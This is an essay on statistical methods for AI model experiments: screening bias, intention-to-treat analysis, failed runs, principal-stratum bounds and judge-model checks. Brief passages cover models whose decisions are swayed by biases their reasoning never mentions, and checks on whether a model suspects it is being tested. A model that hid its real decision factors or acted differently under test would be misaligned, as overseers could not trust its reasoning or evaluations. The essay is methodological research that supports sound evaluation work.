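Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a system prompt makes a model refuse less, and suppose the system prompt has no effect. The researcher tests it only on prompts that the model refused in one baseline sample. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, the model has a 90 percent chance of refusing each of 600 and a 20 percent chance of refusing each of the other 400. At baseline it refuses about 540 of the first group and 80 of the second, so the researcher keeps about 620 prompts.

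| Samples from the 620 chosen prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline samples used to choose them | 100% |
| Fresh samples without the system prompt | 81% |
| Fresh samples with the system prompt | 81% |

A researcher who reused the baseline samples would conclude that the system prompt had cut refusals by 19 percentage points. The baseline rate is 100 percent only because the researcher threw out every prompt that the model happened to answer. When the model gets the chosen prompts again, it refuses them at their usual rates, an effect called regression to the mean. If the system prompt had instead raised refusals to 91 percent, reusing the baseline would have made the increase look like a 9-point reduction.

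Taking more baseline samples reduces the problem. If the researcher drew ten per prompt and kept the prompts with at least eight refusals, nearly all the kept prompts would be of the first kind. Their refusal rate would average about 92 percent in the baseline samples and 90 percent in fresh ones. Drawing a fresh control arm removes this remaining difference.

Screening can also use the response to the treatment itself, as long as it happens in a separate pilot. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common standards for drug regulators. Its guideline *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) discusses run-in periods that identify patients who can tolerate a drug before the trial randomizes them. A researcher could similarly steer the model on every prompt in a pilot, keep the prompts on which the trait appeared, and draw new samples with and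 without steering. Some of the new steered samples will fail the check, and the researcher must keep those. Comparing the new steered and unsteered samples then estimates the effect of steering on prompts where it tends to work.

Language models allow screening partway through a run. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, plan an experiment in which, after a model finishes reasoning about a problem, the program makes eight exact copies of the model's internal state. Each copy is then told to answer in a different language. Runs that never finish reasoning drop out before the copies are made, so all eight languages lose the same runs. The comparison between languages stays fair, though it covers only problems on which the model finished reasoning. Zhu and Wang will report the lost runs and won't replace them.

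### What screening leaves out

A screened experiment can give an unbiased answer to a much narrower question than the researcher started with. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for biases that influence a model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning. Another model proposed attributes that might matter, such as an applicant's gender or fluency in Spanish. The tested model then decided on the original applications, and the researchers dropped any attribute that its reasoning cited as a factor in more than 30 percent of responses. For each remaining attribute, they wrote two versions of each application that differed in that attribute and compared the model's decisions.

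| Task | Attributes before the filter | Fewest removed | Most removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 90 | 8 (9%), Gemma 3 12B | 23 (26%), Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Loans | 152 | 53 (35%), QwQ-32B | 86 (57%), Grok 4.1 Fast |
| University admissions | 79 | 62 (78%), QwQ-32B | 69 (87%), Grok 4.1 Fast |

The filter doesn't bias the measured effect of any attribute, because both versions of an application get new responses. But it greatly changes what a list of detected biases describes. For Grok 4.1 Fast, only ten of the 79 attributes in the admissions task reached the experiment, and none was found to be an unmentioned bias. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that Grok's underlying biases still exist, and that it openly mentions most demographic factors. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 percent of baseline responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1.

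Different attributes pass the filter for each model, so researchers can't use the number of biases found to rank the models by how biased they are. They can still compare a single model's responses to two versions of an application, because screening doesn't bias that comparison. To compare models, they could test every model on the attributes that passed the filter for all of them, or skip the filter and report both each attribute's effect and how often the reasoning mentions it.

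The study also applies a second filter after the treatment. It drops an attribute if the model's reasoning cites it in more than 30 percent of the pairs in which the decision changed. In the hiring task, this removed 55 of the 90 attributes for Gemma 3 12B, compared with eight removed at baseline. The filter suits the study's purpose because it is part of how Arcuschin and colleagues define an unmentioned bias. A reader who wants to know which attributes influence hiring decisions would also need the results for the dropped attributes.

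Screening human participants narrows the sample less. Kane and colleagues found that age and race were modestly associated with answering the mock question correctly, while party, ideology and political interest were not consistently associated with it. Researchers using the method to study attentive participants would still need to check whether those participants resemble the population of interest.

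### When asking first changes the answer

The main argument against screening in surveys is that an early question can influence people. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a survey in Kenya's Rift Valley, where land has long been a source of conflict. The survey tested whether a campaign speech about land won more support from people who felt insecure about their own land rights. Asking about land rights before the speech may get everyone thinking about land, which may reduce the speech's effect. But if interviewers ask afterwards, the speech may change how secure people say they feel.

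The survey randomized the order of the questions. In the subset of the data that Blackwell and colleagues reanalysed, 188 people answered the land question before the speech and 187 answered it after. The estimates suggested that the speech raised support by 25 to 50 percentage points more among people who felt insecure, but these estimates were statistically significant only when the two groups were combined.

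Blackwell and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, asking the question before treatment provides no information about the effect on people who haven't been asked, because the question could in theory reverse every answer. However, they cite two survey studies in which the timing of such questions made little difference. Kane and colleagues left the mock vignette out for a random quarter of participants in two of their samples. They found no evidence that including it changed the overall effect.

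Most model experiments can avoid priming by running the check in a separate call, which doesn't change the model's weights or add to the text it reads in the next call. The researcher can ask a model whether a scenario looks like a test, then run the scenario in a new conversation. Asking in the same conversation before the scenario would introduce the suspicion the researcher wants to measure. Agents that keep notes or files between tasks could also carry the question over, so the researcher would have to reset the notes and files.

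Screening before treatment still requires extra samples. In an experiment with one sample per prompt in each of two arms, taking a baseline sample for every candidate prompt increases the number of runs by at least half.

### Five ways to count a failure

Screening can't prevent failures after the treatment. A model may answer a prompt coherently at baseline and then refuse it, time out or write gibberish when steered. An intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis keeps that run, but the researcher still has to decide what outcome to record for it.

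ICH calls such occurrences intercurrent events, meaning events after treatment starts that affect what an outcome means or whether it exists. The guideline describes five strategies for handling them, each for a different question. It deals only with medicine, and the examples below apply it to model evaluations.

| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome whether or not they took extra medication | Use the steered answer whether or not the trait appeared |
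| Composite | Count stopping because of side effects as a failed treatment | Count an unparseable answer to a maths problem as wrong |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome if extra medication had not been available | Estimate an agent's score if there had been no time limit |
| While on treatment | Measure symptoms up to the patient's death | Measure the harm an agent did before it refused to continue |
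| Principal stratum | Estimate the effect in patients who could tolerate the drug | Estimate the effect on prompts the model would answer in either arm |

The treatment policy strategy is the classic form of intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis. It requires an outcome, so it can't be used when a patient died before the measurement or a refusal has no content to score. ICH describes the composite strategy as a way to apply the ITT principle in such cases, provided that the event is meaningfully informative about how the patient fared.

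A study can use different strategies for different failures. In an evaluation of harmful answers, a refusal can reasonably score 0, but a 0 would be wrong in a test of unequal treatment. An agent that times out may already have done harm, so its score should cover what it did before the limit. But if one arm tends to time out earlier, its agents have less time to do harm, and ICH urges particular care when such events differ between treatments.

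Sometimes a program can't parse an answer only because a bracket is missing, and a person can easily see which option the model chose. If the study is about the model's choices, someone who doesn't know which arm the answer came from can record the choice. The answer should count as a failure if the study is about whether software can use the output.

In medicine, researchers usually have to estimate hypothetical outcomes statistically, because they can't rerun a patient. With a language model, they can often produce those outcomes directly. For example, they can let every timed-out run in both arms continue from where it stopped. Restarting those runs would be a mistake, because only the runs that failed would get a second attempt.

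The filtered estimate doesn't correspond to any of ICH's five strategies, and ICH warns against selecting patients by the events they actually experienced. The principal stratum strategy instead estimates the effect in a group such as the always-passers, which requires stronger assumptions or a different design.

ICH also separates intercurrent events from missing data. Researchers can still measure the outcome of a patient who stops taking a drug, but they may not be able to if the patient leaves the trial. Likewise, a timeout is a result of running the model, but a power cut in the data centre leaves missing data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), a protocol for an experiment with human participants, applies this distinction. It keeps people who fail attention checks after assignment in the main analysis, reports their numbers by arm, and excludes them only in secondary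 analyses. It also notes that ITT still requires assumptions about people who withdraw and leave no outcome.

### Two model studies that plan for failures

Zhu and Wang apply these ideas in detail in their protocol, which they published before running the experiment. They want to know how the language of a problem and the language of the reasoning affect a model's accuracy and costs. The initial plan has 47,520 runs, using three models and 240 problems in eight languages.

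Models often mix languages while reasoning, even when the instructions specify one. Zhu and Wang analyse each run by the language they assigned, and report mixing as a separate outcome. They count a run as a success only if its answer is verified as correct, so refusals, timeouts, malformed answers and prompts that exceed the model's length limit are all failures.

They allow one replacement for a run that fails before the system begins processing the request's content, provided the failure is demonstrably unrelated to the treatment. A lost network connection could qualify, but an overlong prompt could not, because the same problem takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Replacing runs that fail because of prompt length would hide one of the disadvantages the study is meant to measure.

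Runs that crash early use few tokens, so failures can also make a condition look efficient. Filtering on token use can then favor a condition that finishes only the easy problems. Suppose that with English reasoning all 100 runs finish within a token limit and 80 are correct, while with another language only 40 finish within the limit and 38 of those are correct. Among runs within the limit, accuracy is 80 percent for English and 95 percent for the other language. Zhu and Wang will instead report the share of all runs that are both correct and within the limit, which in this example is 80 percent for English and 38 percent for the other language.

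Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether models make better judgments when they give five weighted estimates instead of one. The plan for two later experiments in the study set values for failed responses in advance. Under that plan, an effect could count as confirmed only if the intention-to-treat (ITT) results agreed with the per-protocol results, which exclude failed responses.

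Requiring the ITT and per-protocol estimates to agree guards against a result that depends on the failed runs, but it can reject correct findings. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a guide to causal analysis, explains that the two estimates measure different effects, so a gap between them isn't in itself evidence of bias. Dropping the failed runs may also bias the estimate of the per-protocol effect. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) warns of this problem in trials that drop people who didn't follow the protocol.

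If the two estimates disagree, the ITT result could therefore be right and the other biased by selection. Reporting the disagreement and investigating the failures would make more sense than automatically discarding the finding.

Neither experiment had any missing answers in the end, so the two analyses gave the same results and did not test Jhang's rule in this way. In one experiment, 2,556 of 2,560 calls produced a readable answer at the first attempt. The final data are complete only because the other four were retried, so the first-attempt figure is a better guide to how often the models failed.

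### Choosing a value for failures

Critics of composite scores object that the value given to a failed run is arbitrary. That value can decide the result. Suppose a system prompt tells an agent to check its work more often, which makes more runs hit the time limit. The number of runs that finish, out of 1,000 in each arm, drops from 960 without the prompt to 800 with it. The finished runs have an average harm score of 20 out of 100 in both arms, and the researcher has no record of what the agents did in the runs that timed out.

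| Harm score given to each timeout | Without the system prompt | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.2 | 16.0 | −3.2 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 21.2 | 26.0 | +4.8 |
| 100 | 23.2 | 36.0 | +12.8 |

The system prompt seems helpful if timeouts are harmless and dangerous if they are worse than ordinary runs. A table like this lets readers apply their own value for a timeout. It also shows that the estimate changes by 0.16 points, the difference in failure rates, for every point added to that value. The researcher can say that the system prompt lowers the score only if a timeout does less than 20 points of harm. Better still, the researcher could save the agents' actions and score each timed-out run on what the agent did.

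If both arms have the same failure rate, the value assigned to failures cancels out of the difference, but the effect on the composite can still differ from the effect on the original outcome. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, each arm lost 200 answers to incoherence. Giving those answers any fixed score produces an effect of 12 points, although the ITT effect on harmfulness was 0. The system prompt changed only which answers were coherent, so the 12 points reflect a real change in how much coherent harmful text the model produces. Reporting only that number as "harmfulness" would mislead readers, so the outcome's name should indicate how incoherent answers are treated.

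Using one value for every failure assumes that failures are equally bad in both arms. A worst-case analysis drops that assumption by giving the failures in one arm the lowest possible score and those in the other arm the highest. In the timeout example, the effect could then be anywhere from −7.2 to +16.8 points.

Jhang used this approach for missing answers in the first stage of the study, where the outcomes were probabilities between 0 and 100 percent. Only 21 of 22,212 answers in the main data were missing. Twelve of the 45 planned tests found an effect using complete data, and 11 of those still found one in the worst case. The table shows three of the twelve, in percentage points.

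| Change when models gave five estimates | Complete data | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort: shift after learning an outcome | +1.64 (0.09 to 3.24) | +1.14 (−0.79 to 3.18) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort: same measure | +4.53 (2.76 to 6.45) | +4.11 (1.98 to 6.58) |
| gpt-oss-120b: error in confirming a known outcome | +10.68 (7.61 to 13.81) | +10.04 (6.78 to 14.32) |

The first effect failed because the worst-case analysis added one question to the 89 in the complete data. To lower the average from 1.64 to 1.14, that question must have had an effect of about −43 points, which is very unlikely. The worst case is therefore a harsh test for small effects, even when almost no data are missing. But this finding was already fragile, because its complete-data interval started at 0.09. The larger effects barely changed.

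Zhu and Wang plan a similar test for missing energy measurements. They will let each missing value range from zero to a maximum they fix in advance, and will claim an effect on energy use only if it holds at every extreme. They don't count missing readings as zero, because a broken meter doesn't mean the computer used no power.

### Dilution and false reassurance

The other main objection to ITT is that it averages the effect over units that the treatment hardly reached. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes this in workplace trials of AI tools. Some people who get access to a tool don't use it, so the ITT estimate is typically smaller than the effect of using it. The smaller figure is the useful one for an employer deciding whether to buy the tool, because some employees won't use it after the purchase either.

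The ITT effect can be a good estimate of what assignment does. Some researchers call it "biased towards the null", but *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* points out that this applies only when it is used to estimate the per-protocol effect. Even so, a small estimate can be falsely reassuring in safety research, as it can in drug trials that look for harm.

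This matters in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which randomized 153 novices to an arm with language models or an arm with the internet and had them attempt five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

The trial randomized access to the model, and participants with access may differ greatly in how much they use it. An intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis keeps people who barely consult the model in the model arm. Dropping them would repeat the mistake of dropping the men who didn't take their clofibrate, because the people who used the model most might have done well without it.

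Keeping everyone in the analysis can make an effect much harder to detect in a trial of this size. Suppose that using a model raises the chance of completing a task from 50 to 65 percent, but only 60 percent of the model arm use it properly and the rest gain nothing. The ITT effect is then 0.60 × 15 = 9 percentage points. With 153 people split evenly, the trial would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting a 15-point effect, but only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 9-point effect. These usage figures are invented. Most such trials are no larger than this one. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about trials that measure how much AI helps people, and the median trial they discussed had 110 participants.

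This problem also arises in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If many patients in both arms stop their assigned drug or switch to another treatment, the two arms' outcomes become more alike, even if the drugs are very different. ICH therefore warns that counting every patient is generally not the cautious choice in these trials. Counting every run is likewise generally not the cautious choice when a laboratory hopes to find that a new model gives attackers no more help than an old one, or that steering doesn't make a model dangerous.

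The first remedy is to report how many units the treatment affected as intended. ICH recommends supplementing a treatment policy estimate with an analysis of each intercurrent event, such as the share of patients in each arm who took extra medication. The equivalent in a model experiment is to publish the manipulation check's pass rate in each arm. If steering induced recklessness in only 5 percent of runs, readers will know that the experiment provides little evidence about reckless models.

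The second is to report the confidence interval and check which effects it rules out. In the invented trial, if exactly half of each arm completed the task, the estimate would be 0, with a 95 percent interval of about 16 points either way. If only 60 percent of the model arm had used the model, and the rest gained nothing from access, an ITT effect of 16 points would mean an effect of about 27 points among those who used it. The trial therefore could not rule out a very large benefit to users.

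When planning the sample size, researchers can allow for participants who won't use the model. If a 10-point benefit to users would be worrying and they expect 60 percent of participants to use the model, the trial must be large enough to rule out an ITT effect of 6 points. Halving the effect a trial needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of participants required, so raising usage may be cheaper than recruiting more people.

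The experts in Paskov and colleagues' study proposed evening out participants' skill with AI. Training everyone before randomization would keep the comparison fair, and more participants in the model arm would know how to use the model. ICH cautions that preventing events that would normally happen in practice can make a trial less representative, so training would be a poor choice for estimating what a typical novice gains from access. It would make sense for studying a determined attacker, who would probably learn to use the model well. Seven of the 16 trials the experts discussed aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse.

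Researchers who steer models can raise the pass rate more easily, by choosing the steering strength on separate prompts, as Shih and colleagues did. If they then count every run in the main experiment, the ITT effect will be less diluted and the comparison will stay fair.

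## Estimating the effect among units that pass in every arm

An analysis that counts every run needs an outcome for each one, but some runs have no meaningful outcome. If a model refuses a medical question in one arm, for example, any score for how cautious its advice was would be made up. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, argue that such an outcome isn't missing in the usual sense, because there is no hidden value to recover. As with the emails that officials never answered, an effect on content is defined only for always-passers.

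The effect among always-passers doesn't replace the ITT effect. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that it is a different target, not another way to estimate the effect on the whole population. For the system prompt that only added refusals, the effect was 0 among always-passers but −10 points over all prompts when refusals were scored as 0.

When a filter removes runs where steering failed, the always-passers are usually the wrong group to study, because they would show the trait even without steering. In the earlier example, they are the 10 percent of runs that were reckless in both arms. Nakamura and Imai warn that this group is often small, and may not exist, when the control condition isn't meant to produce the state.

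### A group that nobody can list

Medical statisticians disagree about whether an effect on such a group is useful. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a kidney cancer trial comparing interferon alone with interferon plus bevacizumab. Many patients stopped their assigned treatment. Zhou and colleagues study the patients who would have continued on either treatment, arguing that only this group is informative about how well the drug works. But each patient received only one treatment, so nobody knows whether a patient who continued on the combination would also have continued on interferon alone.

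Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised this objection in a panel discussion, *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. The example was an HIV vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would become infected with or without the vaccine. Doctors can't identify those people, and the group may change once a trial's results change how people behave. Devan Mehrotra defended the approach, which had been used for the primary analysis of a major vaccine trial. That vaccine was less likely to prevent infection, so comparing infection rates alone could have missed a benefit to people who caught the virus anyway.

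*Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) similarly objects that finding out which patients a treatment helps most requires effects by characteristics that a doctor can see beforehand. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that estimating the always-passer effect as a single number requires assumptions that no experiment could refute.

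*Conditional separable effects* (2020) proposes an alternative, which is to imagine splitting the treatment into two parts, one that affects whether the outcome exists and one that affects the outcome itself. A researcher could sometimes actually split a system prompt this way, by testing its safety rules and its tone instructions separately. The method fails if the tone instructions also change what the model refuses.

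The first objection matters less in model experiments. A company deciding whether to use a system prompt has little use for an effect on prompts it can't list, but a researcher asking whether the system prompt changes the model's writing doesn't need the list. Researchers can also often identify the prompts in the group by running each one in both arms. The objection about assumptions applies to point estimates, so researchers can avoid it by reporting bounds.

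### Trimming the passers

In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, a coherence filter made a harmless system prompt appear to raise harmfulness by 15 points. Suppose the researcher knows that 800 prompts pass in each arm and has their scores, but can't match prompts across the arms. Control-only passers all fail in the treated arm, where only 200 prompts fail. So at most 200 of the control arm's 800 passers are control-only passers, and at least 600 are always-passers.

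The researcher can't tell which 600, but can calculate the lowest and highest average that any 600 of them could have. Dropping the 200 highest scores gives the lowest average, and dropping the 200 lowest gives the highest. The same reasoning works for the treated arm.

| Average of the remaining 600 | Highest 25% of passers dropped | Lowest 25% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Control arm | (400 × 40 + 200 × 20) / 600 = 33.3 | 40 |
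| Treated arm | 40 | (400 × 40 + 200 × 80) / 600 = 53.3 |

The effect among always-passers therefore lies between 40 − 40 = 0 and 53.3 − 33.3 = 20 points. The true effect, 0, is at one end of this range. The researcher can conclude that the system prompt didn't make these answers less harmful on average, but can't conclude that it made them more harmful. (The example gives every prompt in a group the same score. If scores varied within groups, the range would be wider.)

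In general:

share of passers to trim = failure rate in the other arm / pass rate in this arm

This gives 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percent. Imai (2008), in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"*, gives the possible range for the always-passers' share, which here is 60 to 80 percent of all prompts. A larger group would mean less trimming and narrower bounds on the effect, so the worst case assumes the smallest possible group. Imai also proves that Zhang and Rubin's bounds are the narrowest possible without further assumptions.

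Aronow and colleagues extend the bounds to any number of arms. The researcher adds up the failure rates in all the other arms before dividing, because each of those arms might lose different units. If three arms each lose 20 percent of their units, the trimmed share is 0.4 / 0.8, or half of the passers in every arm.

### What monotonicity adds

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, narrows the bounds by assuming that the treatment can change results on the check in only one direction. This assumption is called monotonicity. If the treatment can only help units pass, everything that passes in the control arm would also pass with the treatment. The control passers are then all always-passers, so the researcher trims only the treated arm:

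share of treated passers to trim = (treated pass rate − control pass rate) / treated pass rate

Lee applied this to Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Assignment was randomized, but only people with jobs have wages, and training can affect who has a job. For wages four years after assignment, Lee's method ruled out effects below −3.7 percent and above 11.2 percent. Replacing the missing wages with the lowest and highest plausible values, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with missing verdicts, gave a range from −75 to 80 percent.

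At week 90, the bounds were narrow, at 4.2 to 4.3 percent, even though about 54 percent of people had no wage. Employment was nearly equal in the two arms, so there was almost nothing to trim. Without assuming monotonicity, we could not bound the effect with the same data, because too few people were working.

Monotonicity may also be least believable around that time. The programme lowered employment in the first half of the four years and raised it in the second, so around the switch it could easily have been keeping some people out of work while helping others find it. Lee acknowledges that monotonicity is fundamentally untestable, and that it would fail if job-search help got some people into work and led others back into education.

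In the 1,000-prompt example, monotonicity is false. The pass rates are equal, so Lee's method trims nothing and both bounds equal the filtered estimate of 15 points, which is not the true effect. Zhang and Rubin also considered the assumption that always-passers have outcomes at least as high as units that pass in only one arm. This is plausible when passing means surviving and the outcome is health, but it is false here because the questions about crime pass in only one arm and score highest. Assuming it would put the effect between 10 and 18.3 points, a range that also excludes the true value.

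Some model experiments justify assuming monotonicity. For example, if an agent doesn't know its time limit, raising the limit can let more runs finish but can't prevent a run from finishing if it would have finished under the lower limit.

### When the bounds say nothing

With two arms, the bounds without monotonicity are infinite if the pass rates add up to 100 percent or less, because the data are then consistent with there being no always-passers. If the outcome is on a scale from 0 to 100, the bounds can instead stretch from −100 to 100. With more arms, the bounds fail once the failure rates add up to 100 percent, as when five arms each lose 20 percent.

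The bounds can be useless well before that point. Coppock's bounds for the emails to election officials were so wide because the response rates required trimming about half of the replies to white names and 46 percent of those to Latino names. When Aronow and colleagues calculated bounds for their nuclear weapons survey, the ranges for all the versions of the article overlapped.

Coherence filters can produce even wider bounds. In Nadaf's steering experiment, raising the dose from 0.30 to 0.50 left only 4.7 percent of answers coherent. Applying the trimming formula to the misaligned shares at those two doses gives a range of −21 to +100 percentage points for the effect on answers that stay coherent. Assuming that a higher dose never makes an incoherent answer coherent narrows the range only to −13 to +87.

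### One result that survived and one that didn't

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, used Lee's bounds in a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft Copilot. In the first task, pairs wrote a plan for adopting AI. Treated pairs had to discuss the plan on a call and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript, while control pairs worked however they liked. In the second task, participants worked alone. The treated group had first learned to see AI as a "thought partner", while the others had received ordinary software training.

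Many people never submitted a document, especially in the treated arm. Farach and colleagues call their comparisons intention-to-treat, but they could score only submitted documents, so their estimates are filtered on submission.

| | Pair task: quality, out of 22 | Individual task: share of perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, control arm | 93 of 97 pairs | 123 of 194 people |
| Submitted, treated arm | 71 of 97 pairs | 87 of 194 people |
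| Filtered estimate | −4.96 points | +15.2 percentage points |
| Lee's bounds | −7.01 to −3.34 | −10 to +31 |

The structured protocol is still harmful after accounting for selection, since both bounds on its effect are well below zero. The training's apparent benefit could be entirely due to selection, because the people it discouraged from submitting might have been those who would have written imperfect documents.

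Monotonicity here means that the treatment never led anyone to submit who otherwise wouldn't have. The pair result holds without this assumption, because dropping it means trimming only four more documents from each arm. Even if those documents had the most extreme scores possible, the upper bound would rise only to about −2.3 points. The individual result depends completely on monotonicity, because without it as few as 16 of the 194 people in each arm might be always-passers, and the bounds run from −100 to +100 percentage points.

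Bounds account only for the missing documents, not for other differences between the arms. All control participants worked in the morning and all treated participants in the afternoon, so tiredness could explain part of the pair result. The judge model also rated longer documents higher, and control pairs tended to write longer ones. Farach and colleagues avoid selection entirely when they treat submission as an outcome. The odds of submitting a document were about one eighth as high for treated pairs as for control pairs.

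### Running the same prompt in both arms

The researcher needs these bounds because each unit is observed in only one arm. But a language model can answer the same prompt with and without the treatment. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one run in each arm shows whether a prompt is an always-passer. In the 1,000-prompt example, the researcher would find the 600 prompts that pass both times, see that they average 40 in each arm, and report an effect of 0.

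Researchers can repeat some runs to check whether output is deterministic. They shouldn't assume it is, because Chua and Evans found that answers sometimes changed even at the least random setting. When output varies, a prompt has a probability of passing in each arm, and keeping only the pairs in which both runs passed can bring back the bias.

Suppose that half of a model's answers to a prompt score 20 for harmfulness and half score 60, with or without a system prompt. Every answer is coherent without the system prompt, but adding it garbles half of the answers that score 20. The coherent answers then average 40 without the system prompt and 46.7 with it, so comparing only coherent answers would show a 6.7-point increase even though the system prompt doesn't change the harmfulness scores.

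As with screening on baseline behaviour, researchers can solve this by choosing prompts using one batch of runs and estimating the effect using another. For example, a researcher could run each prompt 20 times in each arm and keep the prompts that passed every time. The prompt above passes 75 percent of the time with the system prompt, so it would have a 0.3 percent chance of being kept. The researcher would then run the chosen prompts again in both arms and count every new run.

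Some of those new runs will fail, since a prompt that passes 95 percent of the time still has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 times in a row. If the failed runs have no outcome to score, the researcher can fill in the lowest and highest possible values. With 2 percent of new runs failing in each arm, the range for the effect is only 4 points wide on a scale from 0 to 100.

The result applies only to prompts that pass reliably in both arms. In a study of refusals, these will probably be the less sensitive requests, so researchers should report what share of prompts they kept and which topics they lost. Choosing among 1,000 prompts this way also takes 40,000 runs before the main experiment starts.

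### When the simulated person changes

Pairing has another limit in experiments where a model plays a person, because the treatment may change which person the model plays. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes two copies of a simulated 30-year-old man, each talking to a different health coach. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model may start to play a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the model may play someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please.

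To detect whether the treatment changed the simulated person, Lin and colleagues asked about traits that it couldn't change in a real person, such as race and citizenship. They tested six models in an opinion survey that put a leading statement before the question, and in conversations where an assistant praised or criticized a book or film. Answers about the fixed traits differed between arms in many of these experiments. Their measure of the difference is never exactly zero in a finite sample, so small values don't prove that the person changed. GPT-OSS-20B's frequent refusals could also have distorted the measure.

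Adding detail to the description of the person often helped, depending on the kind of detail. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the two versions of a person less alike for several models. Adding answers to questions closely related to the topic made them more alike.

Identical starting prompts therefore don't guarantee that the same simulated person appears in both arms, which weakens the claim that the experiment shows how one person would respond to two treatments. A paired experiment on the model's own behaviour doesn't have this problem, because its unit is the prompt and any change of character is part of the treatment's effect on the output.

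### Units that would pass if treated

Researchers who drop failed steering runs usually want to know about runs that steering would affect, which include treatment-only passers and always-passers. In *Post-treatment problems*, Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025) define the effect among all units that would pass if treated. One of their examples is a community policing programme in Liberia. Its average effects were largely null, but many communities had only partly carried it out. Hazlett and colleagues wanted to know its effect in the communities that would carry it out if assigned to it.

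The ITT effect is an average over the units that would pass if treated and those that wouldn't, so:

effect among units that would pass = (ITT effect − failure rate × effect on units that would fail) / pass rate

Both rates come from the treated arm. The effect on units that would fail the check is unknown, and Hazlett and colleagues ask researchers to justify a range for it. In the recklessness example, steering raised harmfulness by 6 points on average, and 40 percent of steered runs were reckless. If steering has no effect on the other 60 percent, its effect on the reckless runs is 6 / 0.4 = 15 points. If it raises the harmfulness of the other 60 percent by 0 to 3 points, its effect on the reckless runs is between 10.5 and 15 points.

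The instrumental variable estimate from the same data was 20, because it covers only the runs that steering made reckless. Hazlett and colleagues don't need the exclusion restriction, since they want to estimate the total effect of the treatment. Their approach needs an outcome for every unit, so it doesn't suit experiments where refusals leave nothing to score.

### Correcting errors with three checks

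Hazlett and colleagues assume the check is accurate. Nakamura and Imai study the same group, which they call the engaged, but allow the check to be wrong. They assume that the treatment has no average effect on people who wouldn't be engaged in either arm and never makes anyone less engaged. The effect among the engaged is then the ITT effect divided by the share of people who would be engaged under treatment.

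Estimating that share is difficult because the checks are imperfect, but Nakamura and Imai show that three checks are enough. Three pass-or-fail checks have eight possible combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 100 percent, so the data give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of people who are engaged, and each check's pass rate among engaged and unengaged people. Two checks would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

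This works only if the checks' errors are independent, meaning that passing one check does not predict passing another among treated people with the same true engagement and background characteristics. Engaged people must also be more likely than unengaged people to pass each check, and the treated arm must include both groups.

They applied the method to the experiment on spotting false news, in which 2,454 people read ten tips and 2,453 didn't. Only 65.6 percent of those who read the tips answered all three comprehension questions correctly, but Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6 percent had absorbed the tips. The gap may reflect occasional mistakes by people who had absorbed them. If the questions were equally hard, the figures would fit such people getting each one right about 92 percent of the time, in which case about 22 percent of them would miss at least one.

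The outcome was the gap between people's accuracy ratings for true and false headlines, on a four-point scale. The tips widened that gap by an estimated 0.169 points among engaged people. The two shares imply an ITT effect of about 0.14, and about 0.22 for an instrumental variable estimate that counts only people who passed all three questions as engaged. The larger figure is probably too high, because it divides the whole effect among too few people.

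Filtering can also understate an effect when the checks are imperfect. In a second experiment, participants read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that stressed either public safety or free speech. The safety version lowered support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points among all participants, 39.7 among those who passed all four attention checks, and an estimated 47.9 among the truly attentive. The intervals overlap, so the differences are uncertain.

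### Could three judge models be the three checks?

A researcher could easily have three judge models rate every steered answer, but the judges' errors are unlikely to be independent. All three read the same text, and an answer that only sounds reckless could be misrated by all of them. Nakamura and Imai similarly warn that, with human participants, the method fails if two checks are both affected by something other than true engagement and the measured background characteristics.

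Suppose that 40 percent of steered runs are reckless, another 30 percent only sound reckless, and all three judges pass both kinds. The judges agree on every run, so the method would treat them as nearly perfect and put the share of reckless runs at about 70 percent. The estimated effect among reckless runs would be 6 / 0.7 = 8.6 points instead of 15. Nakamura and Imai's diagnostic test wouldn't reveal the problem, because it looks for checks that are correlated with each other, and shared mistakes make them more correlated.

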